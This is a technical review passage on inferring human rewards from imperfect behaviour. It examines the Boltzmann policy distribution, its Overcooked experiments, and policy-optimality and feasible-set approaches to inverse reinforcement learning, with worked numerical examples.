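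By comparison, the action model is easy to normalise. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses the standard version, in which the denominator is a sum over the actions available in one state. The observer still has to find the value of each action for every candidate reward, but then only adds a few numbers. The denominator of the Boltzmann policy distribution, by contrast, is an integral over every way of behaving in every state.

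### Ways to approximate or avoid the constant

One approach is to estimate the constant from a sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a finite set of proxy rewards and added up the exponential weights of the behaviour that each produced. They found that including the candidate reward in the sample helped.

The other approximation replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over trajectories, raised to the power β. The observer then works out how the robot would behave under the proxy, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations, and runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. A completely specified proxy therefore counts as a fixed amount of evidence, which depends on β. β also bounds the evidence from the commuter's habit, limiting what the observer can learn about the reward even though he knows the policy exactly.

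Sampling takes less computation if the observer can reuse the same behaviour for many candidate rewards. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) computed trajectories once for each proxy reward in a pool, then scored them under each possible true reward. They also asked the designer to choose from small sets of proxies instead of the whole space, so each normalising constant was a sum over a few options. They could then consider a million candidate rewards without further planning while the designer answered.

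The same method would work in principle for the Boltzmann policy distribution. The observer could draw policies from the base measure, record how often each one takes each action in each state, and multiply these frequencies by any candidate reward to get the returns. But the integral depends most on policies with very high returns, and in a large task almost no randomly drawn policy has such a return. The estimate could therefore be far too low, and by a different factor for each reward.

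Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, compared several ways to handle the normalizing constant in the trajectory model. They showed that an observer can ignore the constant in the special case where it is the same for every reward. But in an example about how to hold a cup, a robot that ignores it and assumes a large β always concludes that the person wants the cup vertical, even when the person holds it horizontally. They also tested estimating the constant from a random sample of trajectories and from the best trajectory alone. The random sample works better when people are noisy, while the best trajectory works better when they are nearly optimal, because it then dominates the integral.

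The preferred method, *double Metropolis–Hastings*, avoids computing the constant. The program proposes a new reward and generates an artificial demonstration from someone with that reward. It then compares how well the current and proposed rewards explain the real demonstrations, and does the same for the artificial one. The constants appear in both comparisons and cancel. In simulations with three robot tasks and 100 simulated people per task, this method recovered the reward most accurately, and ignoring the constant was always worst. The method also did best in a study in which ten people physically corrected a robot arm, when the robot allowed for the possibility that each correction built on earlier ones.

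Hoegerman and Losey did not apply the method to distributions over policies, but the algebra carries over. Suppose that the program currently holds a reward r and a guess π at the person's policy. It proposes r′ and draws an artificial policy π′ from the Boltzmann policy distribution for r′. If it is equally likely to propose a move in either direction, it accepts r′ with a probability equal to

[P(r′) / P(r)] × exp(β × [J_r′(π) − J_r(π) + J_r(π′) − J_r′(π′)]),

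or 1 if this is larger. Both constants and the base measure have cancelled, leaving only four returns. Between these steps, the program has to update π to fit the observed actions.

The hard step is now drawing π′. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to approximate the distribution for one known reward. To propose thousands of rewards, the program would need thousands of networks, or a single network that takes the reward as an input. Errors in the artificial policies would also affect the inferred reward, since the cancellation is exact only if π′ comes from the right distribution.

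### Has anyone inferred rewards this way?

Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work, and as of October 2026 no one appears to have published a method that uses the Boltzmann policy distribution to infer rewards. Skalse and Abate observed in 2024 that most algorithms still assumed an optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) follows the same pattern. It cites the distribution as one of the richer models of systematic error, but its robot starts from demonstrations that it treats as Boltzmann-rational. The paper handles one kind of systematic error separately. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee may focus on the laptop and forget to keep the cup away from people. The robot detects that the demonstrations are unreliable about distance to people, discards what it had inferred about that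 feature, and asks the person to choose between trajectories that differ in it. In simulations with five such questions, this method performed 13 per cent better on average than the standard one. For this kind of error, asking a question may take much less work than building a full distribution over policies.

Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference, because a model that predicts people better should also infer their rewards better. They argue that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, no one can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. That claim is too strong, because a poor model of behaviour can still rank rewards correctly. For example, a Boltzmann model with the wrong β will usually identify which route a commuter prefers if she takes that route most of the time.

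Better prediction does not guarantee better inference either. The independent Dirichlet prior predicts the commuter's fifth morning well, but an observer who uses it learns nothing about her goals. Inference depends on how the predicted behaviour changes with the reward. The Boltzmann policy distribution specifies this change, through the bound on repeated evidence and the small weight of rare states, but no one has yet tested it on people whose goals the observer had to infer.

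## Computing the Boltzmann policy distribution and testing it on people

Laidlaw and Dragan first had to find a way to compute the Boltzmann policy distribution, and then tested how well it predicts what people do when the observer already knows their goal.

### Why exact computation fails

The calculation is easy for a single repeated choice. In the three-route example that Laidlaw and Dragan use, routes A, B and C earn 4, 5 and 1. The trajectory model gives B a probability of 72 per cent every morning. The policy distribution gives A a probability of 35 per cent on the first morning and 73 per cent on day five, after four days on A. Both calculations use β = 1. The policy calculation also uses α = 1, counts a single morning's return, and integrates over every possible set of three route probabilities.

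In a larger task, a policy has a separate set of action probabilities for every state. The main test used a cooking game called Overcooked, which has six actions, so each state adds five free numbers (the six probabilities must sum to one). Even counting only deterministic policies, a game with 1,000 states would have 6^1,000 of them, or about 10^778. The trajectory model avoids this problem because it has only one policy, which a program can find by working backwards through the soft values. The policy distribution can't be computed this way, because a policy's choices in one state affect how much its choices in other states matter.

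### A network that holds many policies

Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes two inputs, the state s and a list of random numbers z:

π(·|s) = f_θ(s, z), where z ~ N(0, I).

θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and each number in z is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each z determines the action probabilities in every state, so it defines one policy. To simulate a person, the program draws z once and keeps it for the whole episode. A new draw simulates a different person. Because the same z affects every state, the network can represent people whose choices in different states are correlated.

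In a small test with the agent that walks between an apple tree and a basket, z has two numbers. After training, one number determined which way the agent went around the obstacle on its way to the tree, and the other determined which way it came back. For Overcooked, z has 1,000 numbers. Feeding them straight into the network made training slow and unstable, so the network computes ten weighted averages of them, with weights that depend on the state.

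### Balancing return against variety

The network starts with arbitrary weights, and training has to bring its distribution over policies close to the Boltzmann policy distribution. Training does this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the network's distribution puts more weight where the Boltzmann policy distribution has little. This is equivalent to maximising the policies' average scaled return plus their entropy, a measure of their variety. Training can ignore the normalising constant because it is the same for every θ.

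Nobody knows how to calculate the entropy of such a complicated distribution directly. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore rewrite it as a constant minus the divergence from the base measure μ, scaled to be a probability distribution. The objective becomes

E[β J(π)] − KL(network's policies ‖ μ).

The commuter's two routes show how the two terms trade off. Suppose the better route has a scaled reward of 4 and the worse route 0, with α = 1. Let x be the probability that a policy picks the worse route. The table compares four distributions of x.

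| Distribution of x | Average scaled return | Divergence from base measure | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even between 0 and 1 (the base measure) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Even between 0 and 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Even between 0 and 0.01 | 4.0 | 4.6 | −0.6 |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | 3.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

A network that produced only near-perfect commuters would earn the highest return, but the divergence term would more than cancel the gain. The best achievable objective is 2.6, the logarithm of this example's normalising constant, 13.4. In principle, training the network for each candidate reward would therefore also estimate the constant that an observer needs to infer rewards, though the accuracy of the estimate would depend on how well the network was trained.

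To calculate the divergence, the program would need the density of the network's policies, but it can only draw samples from them. So Laidlaw and Dragan train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the first network's policies from policies drawn from the base measure. It gives each policy π a score d(π). Training raises the score for the first network's policies and lowers it for the base measure's. A perfect discriminator's score is the logarithm of the ratio between a policy's density under the network and its density under the base measure, so the average score of the network's policies equals the divergence. The first network can then maximise

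E[β J(π) − d(π)].

Once the first network has learned the Boltzmann policy distribution for the two routes, a perfect discriminator outputs 1.4 for a commuter who always takes the better route and −2.6 for one who always takes the worse. Their scaled returns are 4 and 0, so the scaled return minus the discriminator's output, βJ − d, is 2.6 for both and for every policy in between. The first network therefore cannot increase its objective by producing more commuters of any particular kind.

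The program trains the two networks alternately. To increase the return, it plays the game with a sample of policies and makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. It does this with proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can change at each step. The program also uses the discriminator to work out how to change the action probabilities to lower the score.

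The discriminator sees only ten states and the actions taken in them. With more than ten, it could tell the two groups of policies apart too easily, and training became unstable. But ten actions can be too few to show how much the groups differ. If the network produced only commuters who always take the better route, its true divergence from the base measure would be infinite. Yet a commuter drawn from the base measure takes the better route ten times in a row with probability 1/11, so the divergence measured over ten actions is only log 11, or about 2.4. The trained distribution may therefore be less varied than the definition requires.

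### Settings and cost

Laidlaw and Dragan set α to 0.2 and the temperature, 1/β, to 0.1. At higher temperatures, the return was nearly zero. In Overcooked, a player earns nothing until a soup is delivered, so a player who makes too many random moves may never score.

Each round of training used 100,000 steps of play. The code that Laidlaw and Dragan published draws 250 policies per round, so each policy plays for 400 steps, or one game of about a minute. The paper lists 500 rounds, so training for one reward in one kitchen takes the equivalent of 87 days of continuous play. The example command in the published code runs for 2,000 rounds.

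Overcooked has two players, but the theory describes one person. Because the players share a reward, Laidlaw and Dragan treat them as a single agent who picks two actions at every step, and give both the same z during a game. The simulated partners therefore have identical habits, unlike two strangers playing together.

### Two ways to learn about one person

Once the network is trained, an observer watching someone play has to work out which values of z would produce that person's behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods.

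The first is *mean-field variational inference*. It approximates the posterior by giving each of the 1,000 numbers in z its own bell curve, with its own mean and width. The program adjusts the means and widths so that the resulting policies make the observed actions likely, with a penalty for moving away from the standard bell curves of the prior. It starts from the previous step's values, so one small adjustment after each new action is enough. The method is still slow, and separate bell curves cannot represent beliefs about how the numbers depend on each other. For example, if either a high first number or a high second number would explain what the person just did, the observer should believe that one of them is high, but probably not both.

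The second method predicts actions without calculating a posterior. The program samples 50,000 policies, plays one game with each, and trains a transformer (the kind of network that underlies language models) to predict the next action from the current state and everything that happened before. For the commuter with α = 1, this would mean simulating 50,000 people for whom route B is better. About 1,770 of them would take A on each of the first four mornings, and about 1,280 of those would take it again on the fifth. A predictor that learned these frequencies would give A a probability of 0.72, which is the exact Bayesian forecast.

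This approach works best for people who resemble many of the simulated ones. The simulations contain few examples of rare habits, so the transformer has to extrapolate for people who have them.

### Simulated apple-pickers

The first test used simulated people in the apple-picking task. Each had a usual way round the obstacle on the trip to the tree and a usual way back. A "consistency" between 0.5 and 1 set how often they went their usual way, so someone at 0.5 chose a side at random each time and someone at 1 always went the usual way.

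Laidlaw and Dragan scored the predictions by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the action the person took. Lower scores are better. A step scores 0.11 if the model assigned that action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it assigned 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

The policy distribution had the greatest advantage over the trajectory model when the simulated people were most consistent. It also did better at a consistency of 0.5, where there was no favourite side to learn. All the simulated people walked straight to their destination, and the policy distribution learned this from their behaviour, whereas the trajectory model kept predicting that they would occasionally turn back. The test confirms that the approximation can pick up a habit, but it provides no evidence that real people have habits, because Laidlaw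 and Dragan built the simulated people to have them.

### Predicting recorded play in Overcooked

For that, they used recordings of people playing Overcooked in pairs, which Micah Carroll and colleagues had collected for earlier work. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), a later study of the same game, describes the task. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both earn the reward.

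Laidlaw and Dragan used three kitchen layouts: Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Each recorded game lasted about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. At every step, the model predicted the player's next action from the game so far. After Carroll's team made the recordings, the rules changed to require players to press a button to start the soup cooking, so Laidlaw and Dragan inserted these button presses into the data.

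They compared the policy distribution with three other models. The first was *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to copy people's actions, using recordings of other games in the same kitchen. The second was a *self-play* policy, which had learned to play well by practising with itself. The third was the Boltzmann trajectory model, also with a temperature of 0.1. Only behaviour cloning used human data from before the game began, but the policy distribution needs to know the reward and the rules.

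The self-play policy and the Boltzmann model predicted people no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution came close to behaviour cloning when it used the transformer, but did worse with mean-field inference. Laidlaw and Dragan show one state from each kitchen in which a player made the same poor move several times during a game. The policy distribution came to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one. They chose these states as illustrations, so the examples don't indicate how often people repeat their mistakes.

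The Boltzmann model's poor score depends partly on the value of β. At β = 0 the model gives every action the same probability, which is the chance baseline. If Laidlaw and Dragan had chosen β to fit the recordings, the model could not have scored worse than chance on them, and it would probably have scored better. But they wanted models that need no human data, so they chose β based on the return. The result is strong evidence against using the Boltzmann model with an untested β, but weaker evidence against the model itself.

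A separate experiment raises doubts about what the transformer had learned. When z had 100 numbers instead of 1,000, mean-field inference predicted people less well, but the transformer did just as well as before. Laidlaw and Dragan then searched directly for the values of z that best fitted the human data, and still could not predict people as well as the transformer did. They don't know why, but suggest that the transformer may be good at predicting behaviour unlike its training data.

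Exact Bayesian prediction should not produce this result, because the probability that a Bayesian observer gives to a whole game is an average over policies, and an average cannot exceed the probability under the best single policy. If the search did find the best z for each game, then the transformer predicted people better than exact inference over the smaller network's policies could. In that case, its success on the recordings comes partly from the transformer itself, not only from the prior that generated its training data.

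### What the "stay" actions hide

Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. The game runs at nearly seven steps a second, so a player who pauses for a second to think adds about seven "stay" actions.

A model can therefore score well while capturing little about cooking. With six actions, random guessing has a cross-entropy of log 6, or 1.79. If 60 per cent of the actions are "stay", a model that always gives "stay" a probability of 0.6 and splits the rest evenly among the other five actions scores 1.32.

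Laidlaw and Dragan repeated the comparison without these steps, and also removed the probability that each model had given to staying still. The Boltzmann model then predicted people better, but still not as well as the policy distribution or behaviour cloning. So Boltzmann rationality had done no better than chance largely because it failed to predict when people would stand still. The policy distribution and behaviour cloning had similar cross-entropies, but the policy distribution's most likely action was correct slightly less often.

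The same analysis tests the independent Dirichlet prior on people. Laidlaw and Dragan sampled thousands of policies from the base measure alone, ignoring the reward, and trained a transformer on them. When every action was counted, this model predicted people about as well as both behaviour cloning and the full policy distribution. But it mostly did so by predicting "stay", and once they removed those steps it predicted people poorly. Its success on those steps may be the prior working as designed, because someone who stands still often faces almost the same state a moment later, where the prior makes a repeated action likely. It still fails to predict where a player will go next, which depends on the player's goal.

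Another baseline started with a randomly initialized network and trained it on each of the player's actions during the game. Like the policy distribution, it used no earlier human data, but its predictions were generally worse. Together with the Dirichlet result, this suggests that much of the policy distribution's advantage comes from using the reward.

### Are people as consistent as the prior assumes?

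To test their choice of α = 0.2, Laidlaw and Dragan also computed the distribution with α = 1. In samples from the distribution, past actions gave more information about later ones at 0.2 than at 1. On the recordings, the transformer trained with α = 0.2 predicted people best in all three kitchens. Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that this supports both their choice of α and their assumption that people are consistent.

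The comparison only partly supports this conclusion, because α affects the predicted rate of mistakes as well as consistency. For the commuter, the smaller α lowered the predicted chance of a first-morning mistake from 0.23 to 0.08. The better forecasts in Overcooked could therefore come from expecting fewer mistakes, expecting people to repeat themselves, or both. One could separate these explanations by adjusting β at each α so that both versions predict the same quality of play. The comparison also covers only two values of α and appears to include the "stay" actions, which are very repetitive.

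### Working with a stand-in for a human

Laidlaw and Dragan then tested whether a better model of people leads to a better teammate. For each model, they trained a "robot" player with simulated people drawn from that model, so it learned the moves that worked best with such partners. For the policy distribution, the robot was paired with a newly sampled partner in each game.

They tested each robot by pairing it with a human proxy, a policy cloned from the recordings they had not used to train the behaviour-cloning model. They ran 1,000 games from each starting arrangement. The robot trained with the policy distribution consistently outperformed the one trained with the Boltzmann model in all three kitchens. It scored close to a robot trained with the behaviour-cloning model, but did not always match it, for example in Forced Coordination.

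This test used a human proxy instead of live people. Laidlaw and Dragan cite Carroll and colleagues' finding that scores with such a proxy correlated well with scores with real people. But the proxy was trained by behaviour cloning, so the test may favour the robot that trained with a behaviour-cloned partner.

They also trained a robot with a memory of its partner's earlier actions. Training it from scratch did not work well, so they gave it the internal state of a network that had already learned to predict people. To their surprise, this robot did about as well as the one without memory. They suggest that such policies may be hard to train. Another possible explanation is that the proxy has no habits of its own, so the robot gains little by remembering what it did. The proxy learned from many people at once and chooses its actions from the current state alone. If half of those people go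 left round a counter and half go right, it will tend to choose a side at random.

Researchers have tested other Overcooked agents with live people. For *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 paid participants each played 20 games with four agents and rated them on questions such as whether the agent got in their way. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people played with an agent that predicts its partner's behaviour and uses the prediction to choose its action. If a soup is ready and the agent expects the person to deliver it, the agent can start on the onions for the next one. This agent scored higher on average in each of the five kitchens than a version without the prediction, though not every difference was statistically significant. Predicting a partner's behaviour can therefore help with real people,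 but this agent used a different kind of model, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy distribution would help too.

Laidlaw and Dragan also assume in all their Overcooked tests that the players want exactly what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game in which players can also make tomato soup, but doing so takes many extra moves. When an agent trained only with partners who had learned to make onion soup was paired with a person who wanted to cook tomatoes, it added onions to the pot and ruined the order. The paper proposes adding partners with many different preferences to the training pool. The policy distribution would produce few tomato cooks, because their policies earn less, and a real one's behaviour would count as a repeated mistake.

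### Replications and successors

As of October 2026, no independent replication of these results appears to have been published. The closest attempt is a comparison that Lerner designed in 2024 but reports he did not manage to run. He planned to use Overcooked recordings from 88 people to test the policy distribution against the Boltzmann model and his own model, in which β depends on the state. Unlike the original tests, the comparison would have tracked who was playing, so it could have shown whether a person's habits carry over from one game to the next. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a later project on assistants that must work out what their users want, cites the original work among the methods for modelling people that it builds on.

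Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, derives nearly the same distribution in order to find good policies for a planner. He treats the exponential of a policy's return as a measure of how plausible it is that the policy is the preferred one. His policies are deterministic and have equal weight before he considers the return, which corresponds to letting α approach zero. For the commuter with a scaled gap of 4, the forecast of the worse route would then start at 0.018, as under the softmax rule, and jump to 1 after she took it once.

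One of Tolpin's examples shows how choosing a policy differs from randomising at every step. An agent can stop and earn 1, or wait, earn nothing and usually face the same choice again. If it chooses a whole policy, it decides to wait with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, however likely the choice is to recur. The maximum-causal-entropy model gives the agent a bonus for randomising on each visit, so waiting becomes more attractive the more often it leads to another choice. If the choice recurs nine times in ten, Tolpin's soft-value equation gives waiting a probability of 0.78.

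Tolpin's approximation runs many candidate policies through the task in parallel, keeps and copies those that do well, and trains a network to propose promising actions, without needing a discriminator. A candidate that returns to a state must repeat its earlier action there, which keeps each one a consistent policy. All the candidates face the same random events, so that none is kept merely because it was lucky. Tolpin tested the method on grid worlds, Blackjack and two standard planning problems, and compared it with a method that rewards randomness in each action. He did not test whether it could replace the neural approximation for predicting people.

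## Inferring which rewards the observed policy nearly maximises

To infer rewards with the Boltzmann policy distribution, an observer must compute a normalising constant for every candidate reward, because the model starts from a reward and spreads probability over policies. In 2011, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed starting from the policy instead. The observer first estimates the person's policy without considering her goals, then works out which rewards that policy would nearly maximise and spreads his belief over those.

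They argue that this makes the prior easier to state. Nobody has an intuition about the right β for a commuter, but an observer may well have a view about how much time her imperfections waste. If the routes differ by ten minutes, he might be 91 per cent sure that she wastes no more than six minutes a morning on average, which corresponds to an exponential prior with a rate of 4 per route gap.

### From the policy back to the reward

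The inference has two parts:

P(r | D) = ∫ P(r | π) P(π | D) dπ,

P(r | π) = ∫ P(r | ε, π) p(ε) dε.

P(π | D) is the observer's belief about the policy after seeing the data. It comes from a prior that ignores the reward, such as independent Dirichlet distributions. The number ε is a tolerance, and p(ε) is the prior on how far from optimal the person might be. For a given tolerance, the observer keeps the rewards under which the policy's loss is less than ε and discards the rest. Among those he keeps, he divides his belief in proportion to some initial weighting, for example equally. The loss is the value that the policy gives up in the state where it does worst:

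loss(π, r) = maxₛ [V*(s) − V^π(s)],

where V* is the value of acting optimally from state s under r, and V^π is the value of following π from there.

The observer learned nothing about goals when his policy prior did not depend on the reward and he chose his prior on rewards independently. Here the second formula links the two, so the counts of her actions are evidence about what she wants.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

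With a finite list of candidate rewards, the observer draws K policies from P(π | D), computes the loss of each policy under each reward, and sorts all the losses. Between two neighbouring losses, raising the tolerance ε admits no new reward, so the integral over ε becomes a finite sum. With an exponential prior of rate c on ε, the interval from ε₁ to ε₂ has weight e^(−cε₁) − e^(−cε₂). The observer then averages the results over the K policies.

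The observer still has to solve a planning problem for each reward to find its optimal value, but does not have to integrate over all possible policies.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also bound the error that comes from using only K sampled policies. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their Theorem 1 says that the expected error in the estimated value function, at the state where it is largest, is at most

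[2 + ½√(ln K)] / [(1 − γ)√K].

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 policies, this is 0.70, on a scale where values can reach 20. With 100 policies it is about 6. The proof has a gap, because it bounds the error at one state and then treats the result as a bound on the error at the worst state. A standard correction adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of states and matters little in small problems.

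The theorem covers only finite sets of rewards. If the set is infinite, the observer can draw a finite sample of rewards and run the same algorithm, but the guarantee doesn't directly apply. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf suggest covering the space of rewards with a fine grid and assuming smoothness, but they leave that for later work. The theorem also concerns only sampling error, so it doesn't ensure that the prior on ε accurately describes people.

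### The two routes

Suppose a commuter takes route A with probability 5/6 and route B otherwise, the better route earns one unit more than the other, and the observer counts a single morning's walk. She loses 1/6 of a unit on average if A is better and 5/6 if B is better. The prior on ε is exponential with rate 4.

| Tolerance ε | Rewards that qualify | Prior probability of this range |
|---|---|---|
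| Below 1/6 | None | 0.487 |
| From 1/6 to 5/6 | "A is better" | 0.478 |
| Above 5/6 | Both | 0.036 |

"A is better" gets all of the second row and half of the third, or 0.496. "B is better" gets the other half of the third row, 0.018. The odds are therefore about 28 to one. For a policy that takes A with any probability p of at least one half, the same steps give odds of

2 exp(4(2p − 1)) − 1.

As p approaches 1, the odds approach 2e⁴ − 1, or about 108, so endless repetition has a limited effect, as it does with the Boltzmann policy distribution.

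P(r | ε, π) is undefined in the first row of the table. Someone who takes A five times in six loses at least 1/6 of a unit whichever route is better, so her policy is not good enough under either reward when the tolerance is below 1/6. The definition then divides zero by zero, and the paper gives no rule for this case, which has almost half of the prior probability in this example.

There are two natural repairs. The observer can discard the impossible tolerances separately for each policy and rescale what remains, or he can add up the weights over all the policies and rescale once at the end. Both give odds of 28 to one when he knows the policy exactly, but four mornings on A don't tell him exactly what it is. With α = 1, 5/6 is only his average estimate, and some policies that favour B are still possible. Averaging over all the policies he considers possible gives odds of 12 to one under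 the first repair and 24 to one under the second.

The second repair gives higher odds because it reduces the weight of policies that waste reward under every candidate. A policy that chooses evenly keeps 14 per cent of its weight, while one that always takes the same route keeps all of it. This repair is the more natural reading of Bayes' rule, since it conditions on the policy and the tolerance being compatible. But Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf intended the observer's beliefs about the policy to come from the counts alone, and under this repair they no longer do.

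An observer who knows that B is better can also use the model to predict day five. Under the first repair with α = 1, he gives A a probability of 0.28 on the first morning and 0.61 after four mornings on A. Under the Boltzmann policy distribution, these probabilities were 0.23 and 0.72.

### Rewards that any policy satisfies

The calculation changes sharply if the observer adds a third candidate, that the commuter is indifferent between the routes. Every policy has zero loss under that reward, so the reward qualifies at every tolerance. In the first row of the table, which was empty before, indifference now gets all of the observer's belief. For the commuter who takes A five times in six, he now gives 74 per cent of his belief to indifference, 25 per cent to "A is better" and 1 per cent to "B is better".

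More data can't fully correct this. A flat reward qualifies whenever any other reward does, so no other reward with the same initial weight can become more probable than it. If she takes A every morning for the rest of her life, "A is better" only becomes as probable as indifference. Under the Boltzmann policy distribution with α = 1, the same observations would favour "A is better" by about 4 to 1, because that model gives an indifferent person a low probability of choosing A so consistently.

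The imbalance exists before the observer sees any behaviour. Although he weights the three candidates equally, averaging over all the policies that α = 1 allows gives indifference a probability of 0.77. He could correct for this by dividing each reward's weight by its average over policies. A lifetime of mornings on A would then favour "A is better" over indifference by about 7 to 1. But that average is a normalising constant for each reward, which reversing the order was supposed to avoid.

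Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf draw their rewards from a Dirichlet distribution, so an exactly flat reward has probability zero, but nearly flat rewards still have a weaker form of the same advantage. The scale of the rewards matters for a similar reason. Halving every reward halves every loss, so a prior on ε is meaningful only if all the candidate rewards share a scale.

### Which errors the prior allows

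The tolerance limits only how much a person loses, so errors can go in any direction and be systematic or random. One commuter might always take a road that is a minute too long, while another takes a road that is ten minutes too long one morning in ten. Both waste a minute a day on average, so they qualify at the same tolerances. An observer who thinks that habits are more common than occasional large lapses has to build that into the prior on policies, for example with a small α.

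This makes the method more flexible than a softmax model, which can never make a worse option more likely than a better one. It doesn't require a model of why she errs. But it also can't use the pattern of her errors, because two policies with equal losses support a reward equally well even if one looks much more like a typical human mistake.

Measuring loss in the worst state causes more trouble, because the worst state may be one where the observer has never seen the commuter act. Suppose she also has to choose between two lunch places. The observer knows which is better for her, again by one unit, but has never seen her choose. With α = 1, he thinks every probability of her picking the worse place is equally likely. If her lunch policy has a larger loss than her choice of route under both hypotheses, it determines the worst-state loss under both, and he learns nothing from her walks.

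Averaging over her possible lunch habits lowers the odds that A is better from 28:1 to about 4:1 (using the first repair). With ten such unseen decisions, the odds are only 1.1:1. In a large task, an observer sees a person in only a small fraction of the states, so an observer using this version of the prior could learn very little. The Boltzmann policy distribution does not have this problem, because separate decisions contribute independent factors. An observer could avoid the problem here by averaging the loss over the states where she usually starts.

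### Tests on a chain of five states

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the method on a standard problem called Chain, in which an agent moves along a row of five states. In the longer comparisons, the reward was 0.2 at one end, 1 at the other, and zero in between. In the first tests, the demonstrator was a program still learning the task that took a random action one time in a hundred. Its mistakes therefore did not follow the softmax form that most simulated demonstrators in this field follow.

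The policy-optimality prior did best when the demonstrations were long. Simple imitation also had enough data to do fairly well then, but the new method was consistently better. The softmax version, which used the multitask reward–policy prior, improved only slowly as it drew more samples.

This is because the softmax version draws its guesses from the prior, and few of those fit a long demonstration. The other program draws its policies from the posterior, so they are all consistent with the observed actions, and more data makes the draws better. Each of its draws takes longer by a constant factor, because the program also has to compute and sort the losses.

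This is evidence about sampling methods more than about people or priors. A better sampler for the softmax model might have closed the gap. In a separate test on the chain, Metropolis–Hastings did slightly better than plain sampling for that model. The chain is also small enough for a long demonstration to cover it, so unseen states would hardly be a problem. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf left the policy-optimality prior out of their larger experiment with random decision problems.

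### Fixed bounds instead of a prior

Some methods replace the prior on ε with a single fixed bound. The table shows the effect of this for the commuter who takes A five times in six. An observer who sets the bound at 0.1 concludes that neither route can be better by a full unit, one who sets it at 0.5 is certain that A is better, and one who sets it at 0.9 learns nothing. A prior on ε averages over these conclusions. A fixed bound is simpler and needs no probabilities, but the conclusion depends entirely on the value chosen.

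Bounds become more useful when several people share the same goal. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider one expert who acts optimally and others who fall short by at most a known amount. Their example is a racing team, which can watch its professionals, test drivers and trainees and has some idea how good each one is. A reward is *feasible* if it makes the best expert optimal and keeps every other expert's loss in the worst state within the stated bound.

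A perfect commuter who always takes A shows only that A is at least as good as B, not how much better it is. Suppose that a colleague with the same preferences always takes B, and that the observer knows she wastes at most two minutes a morning. Then A can be better than B by at most two minutes.

Poiani and colleagues prove a general version. Each weaker expert limits the total harm, summed along the path she follows, from actions she takes that the optimal expert never does. A weaker expert adds no information if she behaves just like the optimal one, or if her bound is so loose that any behaviour would satisfy it. The most informative weaker expert is therefore one who acts very differently from the optimal expert and still does almost as well. Estimating the set of feasible rewards takes more data than with a single expert, since the observer also has to learn what the others do.

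Kim and colleagues don't assume that demonstrators are optimal. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss is within her stated bound. They measure this loss from the usual starting states instead of the worst state, so a demonstrator's poor choices in states she never reaches don't count against a reward.

Suppose that one commuter takes route A five mornings in six and route B otherwise, that another takes each route half the time, and that each loses at most 0.1 units a morning on average. For the first commuter, A can be better than B by at most 0.6 units or worse by at most 0.12. For the second, the routes can differ by at most 0.2 in either direction. If both bounds hold, A is somewhere between 0.12 worse and 0.2 better than B.

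Zero is still in that range, and observing more commuters could not exclude it while the bounds are positive. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues assume that the demonstrators are much better than some baseline, such as random behaviour. They pick the reward that maximises the gap between the average demonstrator and the baseline. In this example, that reward makes A better by 0.2. The bounds limit the size of this preference, and the assumption that people do better than chance determines its direction.

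Kim and colleagues show that adding demonstrators never enlarges the feasible set, and can shrink it to rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal, even if nobody demonstrates that policy. It can shrink this far only if every seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's bound. The demonstrators must together cover the task, and at least some of the bounds must be tight.

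The test used a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals, some of which offered shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and acted as if the others didn't exist. The score measured how much the truly optimal behaviour would lose under the inferred reward. It fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while the score for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. Nearly all of the demonstrators behave as if any given portal didn't exist, so a method that fits the most common behaviour wrongly infers that they prefer not to use it.

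In a second version, each demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The maximum-entropy method improved to 0.330, but the feasible-set method did better, at 0.002. The feasible-set method also did better in a test with a small language model, where five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one arithmetic tool. Its learned scores ranked the correct answer above a near miss 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy and the 50 per cent that a constant score would achieve.

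The grid comparison is somewhat uneven because the maximum-entropy method used a β of 1 for every demonstrator, and a poorly chosen β can make the inferred rewards much less accurate. The simulated demonstrators also made the kind of error that intersecting the sets can correct, since each didn't know something that another knew. If they had all overlooked the same portal, no demonstration would have shown that it was worth taking.

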